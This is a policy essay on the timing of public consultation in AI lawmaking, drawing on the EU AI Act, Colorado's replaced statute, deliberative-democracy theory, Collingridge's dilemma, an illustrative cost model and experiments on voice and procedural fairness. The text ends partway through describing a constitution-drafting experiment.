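# Consulting the public before or after AI rules are made

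## When the public can be consulted on an AI rule, and what that could change

Public consultation is any organised invitation by a rule-maker (a parliament, a ministry, a regulatory agency) to people outside it to say what a rule should be. The invitation may go to everyone or only to a selected group. Most democracies routinely consult when making laws, and most of the governments that wrote the first laws on artificial intelligence (AI) did too, but at different stages. Some asked before anyone had drafted a text, some published a draft and took comments on it, and some passed a law and then negotiated over it with the people it affected. The question is whether the timing affects how fair people think the rules are, what the rules contain, and how long they last.

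The European Commission consulted the public before the EU made its AI Act, from February to June 2020, according to the Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020). The Act entered into force in August 2024. Colorado enacted a broad AI statute in 2024, negotiated over it for two years, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). These two cases don't show that the EU's order was better, because the EU also postponed a central part of its own law in July 2026, and it differs from Colorado in many ways besides the timing of consultation.

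### The four moments

A rule-maker can consult at four moments:

- Before drafting. The government has a problem and perhaps a list of options, but no legal text. The EU's 2020 consultation belongs here.
- On a published draft. People react to specific wording. The best-known version is the US procedure of notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and answers the significant ones before the rule is final.
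- Between enactment and effect. The legislature has voted, but nobody has to comply yet. The talks may concern the statute itself, as in Colorado, or the implementing rules (regulations, decrees, codes or guidelines) that fill in its details.
- After the rules apply. A US agency can, for instance, issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments afterwards.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that tracks how its members make law, uses a coarser split between early-stage and late-stage consultation. Late-stage consultation is more common, at least online. In 2024, 31 of 37 member countries used online consultation at the late stage and 23 at the early stage, according to the OECD's *Stakeholder engagement in regulation*.

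The usual argument for consulting early is that officials grow attached to their own plans. The legal scholar Michele Gilman argues in *Democratizing AI*, a guide to public participation, that once decision-makers have settled on something, public participation easily becomes token. But even when the public is consulted before a rule is drafted, the political decision to legislate may already have been made. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already promised AI legislation in the political guidelines for the Commission's 2019–2024 term. The 2020 questionnaire still asked whether a new law was necessary, and 42% of respondents said it was.

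The labels also depend on which text is meant. Suppose a ministry publishes draft regulations for comment under a statute that parliament passed last year but that has not yet taken effect. The ministry is consulting on a published draft of the regulations, but between enactment and effect of the statute. A fair account of the consultation has to distinguish the two, because the public can still change the regulations but probably can't change the statute.

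### Deployment as a second clock

Companies and public bodies may start using an AI system years before any rule exists, while a draft is going through parliament, or only after the law is in place. Even a consultation held early in the lawmaking process can therefore come late for people already living with the system.

US federal law, for example, requires states to seek "stakeholder input" when they adopt electronic visit verification, a mobile app that records home care workers' locations and hours. The law does not define the phrase, and Gilman reports that labour and disability advocates had no part in the decisions. Carers discovered the app's problems by using it, when their pay arrived late.

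Public views of AI can also change while a government is making a law. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after mass-market chatbots arrived, and finds that acceptance of AI fell. The EU was negotiating its Act at the time. Most of the Europeans who answered the Commission's questionnaire in 2020 had not yet used AI in that form. This is some reason to doubt that one early consultation can settle what the public wants from a law that takes four years to pass.

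### The forms of consultation, and who turns up

Open written comment, in which anyone may send a submission before a deadline, is the cheapest form of consultation. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, a dataset of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules since 2016, found that individuals were the most numerous commenters. But 30.6 million of those comments went to the Federal Communications Commission, which received about 25 million in a single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many of them copies of campaign templates. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, write that industry dominates most ordinary rulemakings and that many draw no citizens or public interest groups at all. Both accounts can be true, because citizens comment in huge numbers on a few well-known rules and seldom on the rest.

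Something similar holds for AI. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal dockets (the files that agencies open for each proposed rule or request for information). They set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much, and individuals wrote about 80% of those. Of the 2,664 that remained after further filtering, businesses sent 709, more than any other group. Members of the public do comment, but mostly briefly, while the long submissions that officials have to work through come mainly from organisations.

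Consultations outside the US rulemaking system can draw very few responses. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations on AI policy: an Australian discussion paper, a US request for comment on AI models whose parameters anyone can download, and a Colombian draft roadmap.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
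| Time open | nine weeks | five weeks | just over a week |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Charities and civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that mostly policy insiders answer such calls. The shares in the table need some caution because Colombia's form asked each person for a work sector. A lecturer writing in a private capacity probably counts as academia there, so Colombia's 1% isn't really comparable with the 74% for the US. The differences in time and publicity are more reliable. Australia, which also ran roundtables and a virtual town hall, has the smallest population of the three and drew the most submissions.

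A stakeholder task force is a group of people, typically from companies, advocacy groups, universities and agencies, who meet over weeks or months and try to agree on advice or a text. The government chooses the members, who can have far more influence than someone who comments through an online portal. Colorado's governor set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted its proposal nearly word for word, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. A task force can also take comments. California's expert group on the most capable AI models published a draft report in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

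Citizens' assemblies try to avoid both self-selection and hand-picking. The organisers choose members by lot, give them several days of briefings and discussion, and ask them to write recommendations. The general term for such a group is a minipublic. Most people invited decline, so organisers usually fill the places by quotas for age, sex, region and education. The group then resembles the population in those respects, but its members may still be more interested in politics than average.

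A deliberative poll also starts with a representative sample, but it produces percentages rather than a text the participants have agreed on. Researchers survey the participants, give them balanced reading material and time to discuss it, then survey them again, usually comparing the result with a control group that had neither the material nor the discussion. This shows the government how opinion changes when people know more.

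Gilman notes that intensive forms of consultation generally do more to shape decisions, but they can shut people out because few can take part. Public hearings are a traditional form open to anyone, but the people who attend tend to be better off than those who work odd hours or look after children.

### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Perceived legitimacy is how far people see a rule, and the procedure behind it, as fair and worth obeying. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly defines legitimacy as an audience's judgement that someone is exercising power rightfully. Researchers usually measure perceived legitimacy by survey, so the result depends on whom they ask. People who took part in a consultation may rate a rule's legitimacy quite differently from the wider public, most of whom never heard of the consultation.

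Whether a court would uphold the rule, given the procedure the rule-maker followed, is a separate question of legal validity. A US agency that takes comments and answers the significant ones has done much to protect its rule in court, even if no ordinary citizen wrote in and the text didn't change. Tran and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Love that agencies often acknowledge comments they mean to reject because doing so builds a defensible record. In many countries, a statute is valid whether or not parliament consulted anyone, though people may still resent it.

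The OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook* holds that people are more likely to support and comply with rules when they have had a meaningful chance to shape them. It also warns that governments discourage people from taking part again when they never explain what they did with the comments. On average across OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to OECD survey data cited by Aaronson and Moreno. A high legitimacy score isn't always a good sign. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) raises the possibility of "legitimacy before protection", where published inventories and roadmaps lead people to trust AI governance before they have any enforceable rights. The paper presents this as a risk to test and has no evidence yet that it happens.

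Content change is a difference between the draft and the final text, or between a first law and a later one, that someone can trace to what people said in consultation. Measuring it requires both texts. For US rules, Spangher and colleagues used language models to break proposed and final rules into single provisions, such as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and then matched the two sets. Where both texts existed, 57% of the proposed provisions remained in the final rule, either unchanged or modified. Public comment doesn't explain all of the other 43%. An agency may also drop a provision because a new administration has arrived or because its own staff found a mistake, so a researcher still has to connect particular comments to particular edits.

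Comparing the draft with the final text is a better way to judge a consultation's effect than relying on official assurances. Colombia's science ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated public contributions into its roadmap. But when they compared the two versions, they found that the final one, released six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content and did not point out any changes. Consultation before drafting is even harder to assess because there is no draft to compare. At best, one can compare the options in the consultation paper with the first legal text, but only loosely. If early consultation matters most, as its supporters believe, the most important effects on content are also the hardest to detect.

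Durability is how long a rule survives. It can be measured by the number of months until the first delay, rewrite or repeal, and by the share of the original duties that remain. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the regulation amending it on 27 July 2026, just under 24 months later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. But the amendment largely postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for one group and to 2028 for another, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Colorado's replacement law removed the duty of care that the 2024 statute had placed on companies building and using AI. A count of months alone would treat the EU's delay and Colorado's repeal as the same kind of event.

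Both measures have flaws. The share depends on how one weighs the duties, since one broad duty of care may matter more than ten notice requirements. Recent laws are also hard to judge, because a statute from 2025 hasn't yet had 24 months in which to fail. And a rule can last for decades because it doesn't restrain the people it was meant to restrain.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if laws with early consultation turned out to last longer, that would not show that consulting early made them last. Governments choose when to consult, and those that do so before drafting may well be the ones with time, a secure majority and a capable civil service, all of which help a law survive anyway. In the OECD figures, countries that systematically put draft laws out for online consultation also score above average on the overall quality of their engagement, which is consistent with this explanation.

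Conflict also drives consultation. A rule that nobody objects to doesn't draw 25 million comments. Colorado's replacement law came out of several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared the cost to business, as the law firm Taft describes in *Colorado Act Legislation*. The same conflict led to both the talks and the repeal, so it would be a mistake to blame the repeal on the talks or their timing. If the legislature had held those talks before voting, it might have written a more durable law, or it might have passed nothing. Bills that die during early consultation are left out of the comparison, which makes early consultation look more successful than it is.

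Lobbying makes it hard to tell how much public comments change a rule's content. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024) covers 239 US rulemakings, and the wealthier organisations in its data were more likely both to comment and to see agencies address their concerns, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. A firm that gets its way after commenting may already have had influence with the agency, and would have had it without any consultation.

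Elections and outside pressure also affect whether a rule lasts. A new US administration can withdraw its predecessor's policies however carefully the predecessor consulted. Ropes & Gray attributed Colorado's retreat partly to scrutiny from the federal government, which had no part in deciding when the state consulted the public. Only a handful of broad AI laws exist, so researchers are unlikely to find two that match in politics and ambition and differ only in when the public was consulted. Experimenters can assign the timing at random, but they do so with small or hypothetical decisions. They can then measure how fair people find the outcome, but not whether a law survives a change of government.

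## Arguments for consulting early and for legislating first

Researchers cannot rerun a country's AI lawmaking with the consultation at a different time, so much of the case for either order rests on reasoning about how officials, companies and citizens behave. People who favour consulting before drafting worry that opinions and commitments will become fixed before the public can speak, while those who would legislate first worry about who benefits from delay during consultation.

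### Talking before there is a text

Once a draft is published, a minister who has defended a clause in parliament looks weak if she drops it, companies pay lawyers to fight over single words, and campaigners tell their members that the bill is a triumph or a disaster. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked for a public debate on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, argued more generally for "upstream" engagement, meaning public discussion early enough to influence which technologies get developed and for what purpose.

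Wilsdon and Willis's warning example was GM Nation?, a debate on genetically modified crops that the British government sponsored in 2003. An independent evaluation found that the debate had too little money and too little room for real discussion, and failed to reach people who weren't already involved in the issue. Wilsdon and Willis thought the timing was perhaps a bigger flaw. By 2003 the biotechnology industry had made its commitments, and the debate could no longer change the direction of research. The government also never explained what it would do with the results.

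They also complained that officials tend to ask the public whether a technology is safe, when many people also want to know why anyone needs it, who will control it and who will benefit. A bill can narrow the discussion in a similar way. If it sets conditions for police use of facial recognition in the street, its drafters have already decided that the police may use it. People who want a ban, or who think existing privacy law is enough, can still respond, but officials revising the details will have little use for their responses. Before drafting, a ban and no new law are both still possible. Consulting early doesn't guarantee open questions, though, because whoever writes the questionnaire can also narrow the subject.

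Some evidence suggests that early participation can stop a project altogether. US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major action, with public input, before they approve it, and Gilman reports that this process can push agencies to abandon projects that the public is likely to oppose. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that such assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance and that many have shrunk into a paperwork requirement. Both can be right if agencies drop a few unpopular projects while most assessments change little. Neither source is describing legislation, though.

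Britain had also tried upstream engagement on GM crops nine years before GM Nation?. In 1994 the Science Museum and a government research council held a three-day conference in London at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts on plant biotechnology and wrote down their conclusions. Wilsdon and Willis report that nothing connected those conclusions to any decision. The controversy over GM crops followed anyway, so consulting early is not enough. Wilsdon and Willis contrast this with human embryology, where public deliberation began in the 1980s and kept pace with the science, and where many people think the process worked. But embryology offered treatments to patients, while GM crops mainly offered products to farmers and seed companies, and this may explain the difference as well as timing does. Demos also seems to have grown less sure about early engagement. The Soft Machines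 blog post *Uncertainties about public engagement* describes the think tank's follow-up report as much more hesitant than the 2004 pamphlet.

Wilsdon and Willis also distinguish three reasons a government might consult the public. It may believe that citizens have a right to speak, want their trust, or want a better decision. Timing probably matters most if the aim is a better decision, because the public can only improve a decision that officials haven't yet made. A late but courteous hearing could perhaps still earn some trust.

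Early consultation might also make people more willing to obey the rule. Experiments on the voice effect find that people judge a decision fairer when they, or people like them, had a say in it, and someone who thinks a rule is fair has less reason to evade it. This is more plausible for individuals than for large AI companies, which can weigh the likely fine against the profit. But Wilsdon and Willis warn that public engagement backfires when it has no visible effect on policy, and the effects of early consultation are the hardest to see.

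### Lafont's objection to minipublics

Before a government drafts AI rules, most people have no settled view for it to collect. This makes minipublics attractive, because their organisers can give a random sample of people the time and information to form a view. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that giving such a group the power to decide would make a political system less democratic.

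Supporters of minipublics value them because the sample resembles the population (Lafont calls this the mirror) and because discussion improves its members' opinions (the filter). Lafont argues that the discussion makes the sample less representative. Members start with much the same views as everybody else, but after several days of briefings and debate many of them have changed their minds, while the rest of the country hasn't. In a 2011 Japanese deliberative poll on pensions, support for a system of individually funded accounts fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% after it.

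If the government then does what the sample recommends, a citizen who still holds the original view has to live under a decision whose reasons she may never have heard. She can't assume that she would have changed her mind too, because some members heard the same evidence and didn't. Lafont calls this blind deference. Lafont argues that the sample being better informed doesn't justify the decision, because the same reasoning would justify handing the decision to experts, who are better informed still.

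Lafont's objection to a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit also bears on whether rules last. Pettit proposed that a commission of experts and ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont answers that this would inform the commission but leave everyone else as easy to stir up as before. European voters, she suggests, would resist a campaign to bring back the death penalty because the public as a whole has settled the question. If she is right, an AI law based on a citizens' assembly that few people had followed would be easy to attack at the next election.

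Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, summarises a journal issue in which ten scholars responded to the book-length version of Lafont's case. Defenders of minipublics point out that a government that ignores them will usually fall back on ordinary opinion polls, which record the impressions of people who have hardly thought about the subject. They add that members can publish their reasons and afterwards live under the same rules as everyone else. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge replies that citizens who authorise a body, and can withdraw that authority, aren't deferring blindly. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, rejects this, arguing that people could authorise a dictator on the same terms and still have no influence over his decisions. She doesn't object to delegation as such, because voters who pick a party that shares their values have some reason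 to expect decisions they would agree with, so their deference isn't blind.

The objection has less force against minipublics that only advise, as nearly all do. Lafont even favours what she calls anticipatory uses, where the public has no opinion on a subject because it doesn't know what is at stake. One of her examples is gene editing, and a first law on AI looks like a similar case. The members would find out which choices matter most and tell the wider public, which would then debate what to do. This supports consulting before drafting, but it also makes the process longer, because a whole country needs time to hear the findings and debate them.

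### Collingridge's dilemma

There may be little to ask the public about early on. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

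Collingridge's dilemma is that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee, but by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Early on, the technology has few users, and many of its effects appear only once large numbers of people rely on it. Later, it becomes what Collingridge called entrenched: companies have built factories or data centres, customers have reorganised their work, and all of them have something to lose from change. For AI rules, the dilemma gives some support to each side. Before drafting, few people have seen the harms they are consulted about, but after the rules apply, their answers are hardest to act on.

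*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience, mostly in environmental and safety regulation, and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Regulators have done well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. They caught up with exhaust fumes, for example, after millions of dirty cars were already on the roads. They have also done well with systems such as civil aviation, where a modest number of competent organisations could build in several layers of safety. They have struggled where the harm works in a new way, where it depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities.

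AI falls on both sides of this divide. Discrimination in hiring is a familiar harm, so a legislature can write a rule against it without years of experience with AI recruitment software. General-purpose models are very broad and loosely defined, so an early consultation on them will probably miss more. A government could reasonably legislate at different speeds for the two. The approach that succeeded with cars also requires that the damage done while regulators catch up be reversible.

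Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma was to stop looking for the right moment to control a technology and to make decisions that people could correct cheaply and quickly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this answer. His approach meant keeping several technical options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown, and continuing the public debate for as long as the technology is in use. He also distrusted the experts hired by governments and large firms, because he thought they were too optimistic about the technologies they advised on.

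Applied to legislation, this would mean passing a law that is easy to amend, leaving the uncertain details to implementing rules, and consulting at several of the four moments. The drawback is that such a law is also easy to weaken. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never said how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could make themselves heard against more powerful interests.

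### The case for legislating first

Most people find it easier to criticise a text than to invent one. Almost anyone asked whether companies should be open about their use of AI will say yes. If they are shown a clause that requires lenders to explain an automated refusal within 30 days, a lender can say that its supplier won't disclose how the model works, and a debt adviser can say that 30 days is too late for someone about to lose a flat. Comments like these can change a text, but a legislature can get them by publishing a draft, without enacting anything. On this point alone, the best order would be to draft, consult and then vote.

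The bargaining argument does require a law to have passed. Without one, a company that opposes regulation gains from every month of talks, because it stays unregulated if no agreement is reached. Once a statute has passed with a date for taking effect, the company will be bound by it if talks fail, so it has a reason to offer terms. Advocacy groups may gain most from this, since they rarely have much else to bargain with.

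But this only works if the company believes the law will take effect on the set date. If it expects the legislature to delay or repeal the law, it can lobby for that, and the pressure shifts to the law's supporters. Colorado's advocates lost the duty of care that way, though they might have got even less without a statute.

Delay also favours those already deploying AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes environmental regulation as chasing products that are already in wide use and have economic and political interests behind them. An employer that has replaced part of its personnel department with software will resist a ban much harder than one that is still considering the purchase. Twelve months of consultation therefore increases opposition to the rule as well as postponing it. The disadvantage need not be permanent, since the article finds that advocates of control tend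 to lose the first round or two and win later, at least when the way the harm arises is well understood.

Supporters of legislating first also argue that AI advances too quickly for a long consultation to keep up. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the leading models can complete in about half of attempts. In its original data, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the same rate, it would more than triple during a twelve-month consultation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a later METR assessment from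 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged that progress was rapid and becoming harder to measure.

Rapid AI progress is not clearly a reason to skip consultation in particular. The European Commission's 2020 open consultation took about four months of the four and a half years between its launch and the AI Act's entry into force. Most of the time went on drafting and negotiation, so skipping the consultation would have saved little time. Fast progress makes delay more harmful, but it also makes mistakes more likely, because the systems that the drafters of a hurried statute had in mind may be out of date before it takes effect.

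### An illustrative break-even

Made-up numbers can help weigh these arguments against each other. Suppose a draft AI law has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault, and the fault does 100 units of harm if nobody corrects it. The government has two options.

- It can consult first. This catches 80% of serious faults, and fixing them on paper costs nothing, but the law arrives 12 months later. Each month without the law costs D, in the same units as the harm.
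- It can legislate first and consult afterwards. The law arrives at once, but later consultation catches only 50% of serious faults, and each correction costs 20, because companies have already started to comply and the legislature has to act again.

Consulting first leaves a fault in place with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, for an expected harm of 10 and a total expected cost of 12D + 10. Legislating first leaves a fault in place with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for an expected harm of 25, and adds an expected correction cost of 0.25 × 20 = 5, for a total of 30. The totals are equal when D is about 1.7 a month, or one-sixtieth of the harm from an uncorrected fault. If a month without the law costs more than that, the government should legislate first. Consulting first has a total cost of 22 at D = 1 and 34 at D = 2, compared with 30 for legislating first.

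The answer depends on nearly every assumption. The table shows the break-even value of D when one assumption is changed at a time. Legislating first is cheaper when the real D is above that value.

| Assumption changed | Break-even D per month |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67 |
| Early consultation takes 6 months | 3.33 |
| Early consultation takes 24 months | 0.83 |
| Early consultation catches 50% of faults | 0.42 |
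| Later consultation catches 80% of faults | 0.67 |
| Chance of a serious fault is 0.2 | 0.67 |
| An uncorrected fault does 200 units of harm | 2.92 |
| Each later correction costs 60 | 2.50 |

The fourth row shows the effect of Collingridge's first problem, ignorance. If people consulted early can't foresee the faults, most of the advantage of asking them disappears, and if they catch fewer than 40% of the faults, legislating first is better even when delay does no harm. Entrenchment raises D, because systems spread while the government consults, which favors legislating first. It also makes later corrections harder, which favors consulting early. Rapid AI progress has similarly opposing effects, since it probably raises both D and the chance of a fault.

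The model also leaves out the chance that early talks end with no law at all. If that chance is one in ten, and having no law costs 100, the break-even falls to about 0.9. Nor does the model count the gain if consultation shows that the country didn't need the law. Adding all the costs together also hides who bears them. Delay mostly hurts people affected by unregulated systems, while the cost of corrections falls largely on companies and the state, and a government might not want to weigh a unit of each equally.

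The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the law "arrives at once". Legislatures often leave a year or more between enactment and effect, partly so that the parties can negotiate. If a statute enacted first takes effect only after 12 months, the public waits as long as it would for a law that followed a consultation. Both options then incur the same 12D, and consulting first is better by 20 units whatever D is. The original break-even returns only if the law that followed the consultation also needs a 12-month grace period.

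## Experiments on having a say before or after a decision

The break-even comparison leaves out how people feel about the way a law was made. If early consultation makes citizens more willing to accept the result, a government might tolerate some extra delay. Surveys of people who joined real consultations can't easily show whether consultation has this effect, because people who already like a project may be more likely to take part. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets a say, or who reads about a government that consulted the public.

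### A say that comes too late

The laboratory study closest to the question is *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, which the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1990. They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand gave the procedure the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

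Psychologists have two main explanations for the voice effect. People may want a say because it helps them get the result they want, or because being heard shows them that those in charge respect them. The 1990 experiment supports both explanations. Students who spoke after the goal was set could not influence it, so something other than influence must have raised their ratings. But speaking beforehand raised ratings further, and the students' sense of control accounted for part, but not all, of the voice effect.

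These results give some reason to consult early, and some reason to think that a late consultation is better than none. But the students who spoke after the decision had less hope of changing it than people consulted late on most laws, because a legislature can still amend a statute before it takes effect. The students were more like people at a town hall meeting where officials explain a law they don't intend to change. They were also judging a goal they had to work towards themselves, while an AI law affects most citizens less directly.

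Later researchers have mostly varied whether people get a say, and seldom when they get it. Their results are mixed. Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska (2017), in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers*, found that people who could state an opinion before a decision were kinder afterwards to the decision-maker, whatever the decision. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, describe an experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse in which a decision-maker divided $20 between himself and a participant, and always kept $17. Participants who had a chance to speak first thought him less fair and were less satisfied with the decision than participants who didn't.

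The difference may be that Kleine and colleagues' decision-makers were impartial, while the man with the $20 had money at stake himself. Citizens who believe a ministry mainly wants to attract AI investment might react like the people in the money game.

Having a say also raises people's hopes. Hildreth and Moore found that when everyone had a say before a competition, people became more confident that they would win, though not all of them could. As in the 1990 experiment, this confidence only partly explained why people found the procedure fairer. A consultation on an AI bill may similarly raise the hopes of both the companies and their critics, and then disappoint at least one side.

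Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that the reasons a decision-maker gives affect how fair people think a decision is, independently of whether they had a say. A government that consults too late to change much might therefore still benefit from explaining its decision.

### Advice that the government adopts or ignores

Most people affected by an AI law will have no part in making it, and at best they will read that other citizens did. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested how people react to such news. In June and July 2020 they surveyed 3,102 members of an online panel in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Each person ranked eight transport measures, such as bicycle lanes and train infrastructure, and then read one of five versions of an invented newspaper story.

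In three versions, the Flemish government had asked a minipublic of 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens heard from experts, talked in small groups, voted, and recommended two measures. The government then adopted both, one or neither, and replaced any it rejected with other measures from the list. In the remaining versions, the government decided without a minipublic, either after internal discussion or after consulting widely with experts and interest groups.

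Respondents then rated the process, the decision and the government on seven-point scales. The table compares people who read about a minipublic with people who read that the government had decided after internal discussion.

| Rating | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
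| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | no significant change | −0.24 |

Adopting one of two recommendations also lowered support, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, although the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Results were much the same when they compared the minipublics with the version in which the government consulted experts and interest groups, except that the gain in trust on transport was no longer significant.

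Whether or not they liked the measures, readers thought the process was fairer if the government had followed the panel rather than ignoring it. Personal preference mattered more for whether they accepted the decision. Among people who favoured the measures, ignoring the panel did not clearly reduce acceptance.

Governments often don't adopt all of the public's recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite OECD figures on 55 minipublics, in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50%, and none in 10%. In a study of 39 cases of citizen participation in Spain, governments implemented all of them in about 10% of cases, some in 80%, and none in 10%. Weighting the Belgian effects by these frequencies gives a rough estimate of an average consultation's effect. The fairness rating would rise by 0.03 to 0.12 points at the OECD's rates and fall by 0.12 to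 0.26 points at the Spanish rates.

This calculation is crude because a government can adopt a recommendation and never implement it, and partial adoption in real cases ranges from nearly all of the advice to almost none. But it suggests that the benefit disappears unless governments follow the advice in full fairly often.

The Belgian researchers did not vary when the consultation took place, but their result bears on timing because a government usually has less room to adopt advice once a law has passed. If a citizens' assembly then recommends banning something the law permits, the government will probably refuse, and refusing would make it look worse than if it had never convened the assembly.

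Early consultation doesn't remove this danger, because a government can ignore early answers too. Late consultation can still leave room for changes, as Colorado's working group showed, though that group was not a minipublic. In the Belgian experiment, the important factor is whether the government follows the advice, and timing matters only so far as it makes that easier or harder.

### A say on the main choice or on the details

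A government that consults the public after making a decision can avoid rejecting people's suggestions by asking only about what is still open. For example, after passing a statute on automated hiring, it might ask how long employers should keep their records, and could then adopt nearly every suggestion. Three Dutch experiments suggest that people notice the difference between this and being consulted before the decision.

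*Public participation in decision making, perceived procedural fairness and public acceptability* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2020) includes a scenario in which a university faculty plans to become more sustainable by moving lectures to a campus outside the city. One group of students read that they would have a say on everything, including whether to move at all, and could propose other projects. Another group read that the faculty had already decided to move, but that they could still help choose whether morning classes would start at seven or eight, evening classes would end at nine or ten, and weekend classes would fall on Saturdays or Sundays. Across the experiments, participation made the process seem fairer, particularly when people could influence the major aspects of a project.

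Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing consultation before drafting with consultation after enactment, but its groups differed in more than how much say they had. Students with the smaller say also learned that they would have weekend classes, so they may have disliked the process partly because they disliked the news. A better test would give both groups the same final timetable and vary only what they could discuss.

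An experiment on a wind park tested whether participation helps at all. Students who read that the public would fill half the seats on a board that would make all the decisions rated the fairness of the process at 4.27 out of 7, against 3.05 among those who read that the energy company would decide alone. But they found the wind park hardly more acceptable (5.03 against 4.88, a difference that could easily be chance). People who thought the process fair tended to like the project more. Once the researchers held perceived fairness constant, however, participation was associated with lower acceptability, so it must also have lowered acceptability in some other way.

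The main analysis in the wind park study included only 90 of roughly 220 students, because the other 129 failed a question about who could take part in the decisions. Liu and colleagues say that the pattern stayed the same when they included those students. Still, many students evidently didn't understand who would decide, even right after reading a short text about it. Readers of ordinary news about an AI bill are unlikely to do better.

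### Taking part in writing a constitution

Respondents in the Belgian experiment read about other people's advice. In Hirschl and Hudson's *A Fair Process Matters*, respondents themselves commented on an invented draft constitution, then returned later to see a revised version. Hirschl and Hudson ran two online experiments in 2021 in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States. They measured legitimacy with several questions about support for the constitution.

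One experiment used only five articles, on subjects such as the right to life, taxation and term limits. Three groups of respondents voted on which way each article should change. When they returned, one group saw that every article had changed the way they voted, another saw that every article had changed the opposite way, and the third saw random changes. A control group did not vote and also saw random changes.

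Respondents who got everything they had voted for were no more supportive of the constitution than the control group, and those who lost on everything were no less supportive. Those who saw random changes, and so typically won on some articles and lost on others, supported it slightly less. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that winning on two articles may make losing on the other three more obvious. That would fit the Belgian result for partial adoption, but the effect was weak.

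This experiment is hard to interpret because people whose votes had all succeeded were less likely than the control group to say that the text included their views. If they had forgotten how they voted, or didn't see the connection between their votes and the text, the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when people know that officials listened to them.

The other experiment used a whole constitution of nearly 8,000 words, adapted from the draft that Iceland produced in 2011 with help from the public. Some respondents could write comments. Others received a summary of the comments and a description of how carefully the drafters had handled them. Three weeks later everyone saw the same lightly revised text, which the researchers had not changed in response to the comments.

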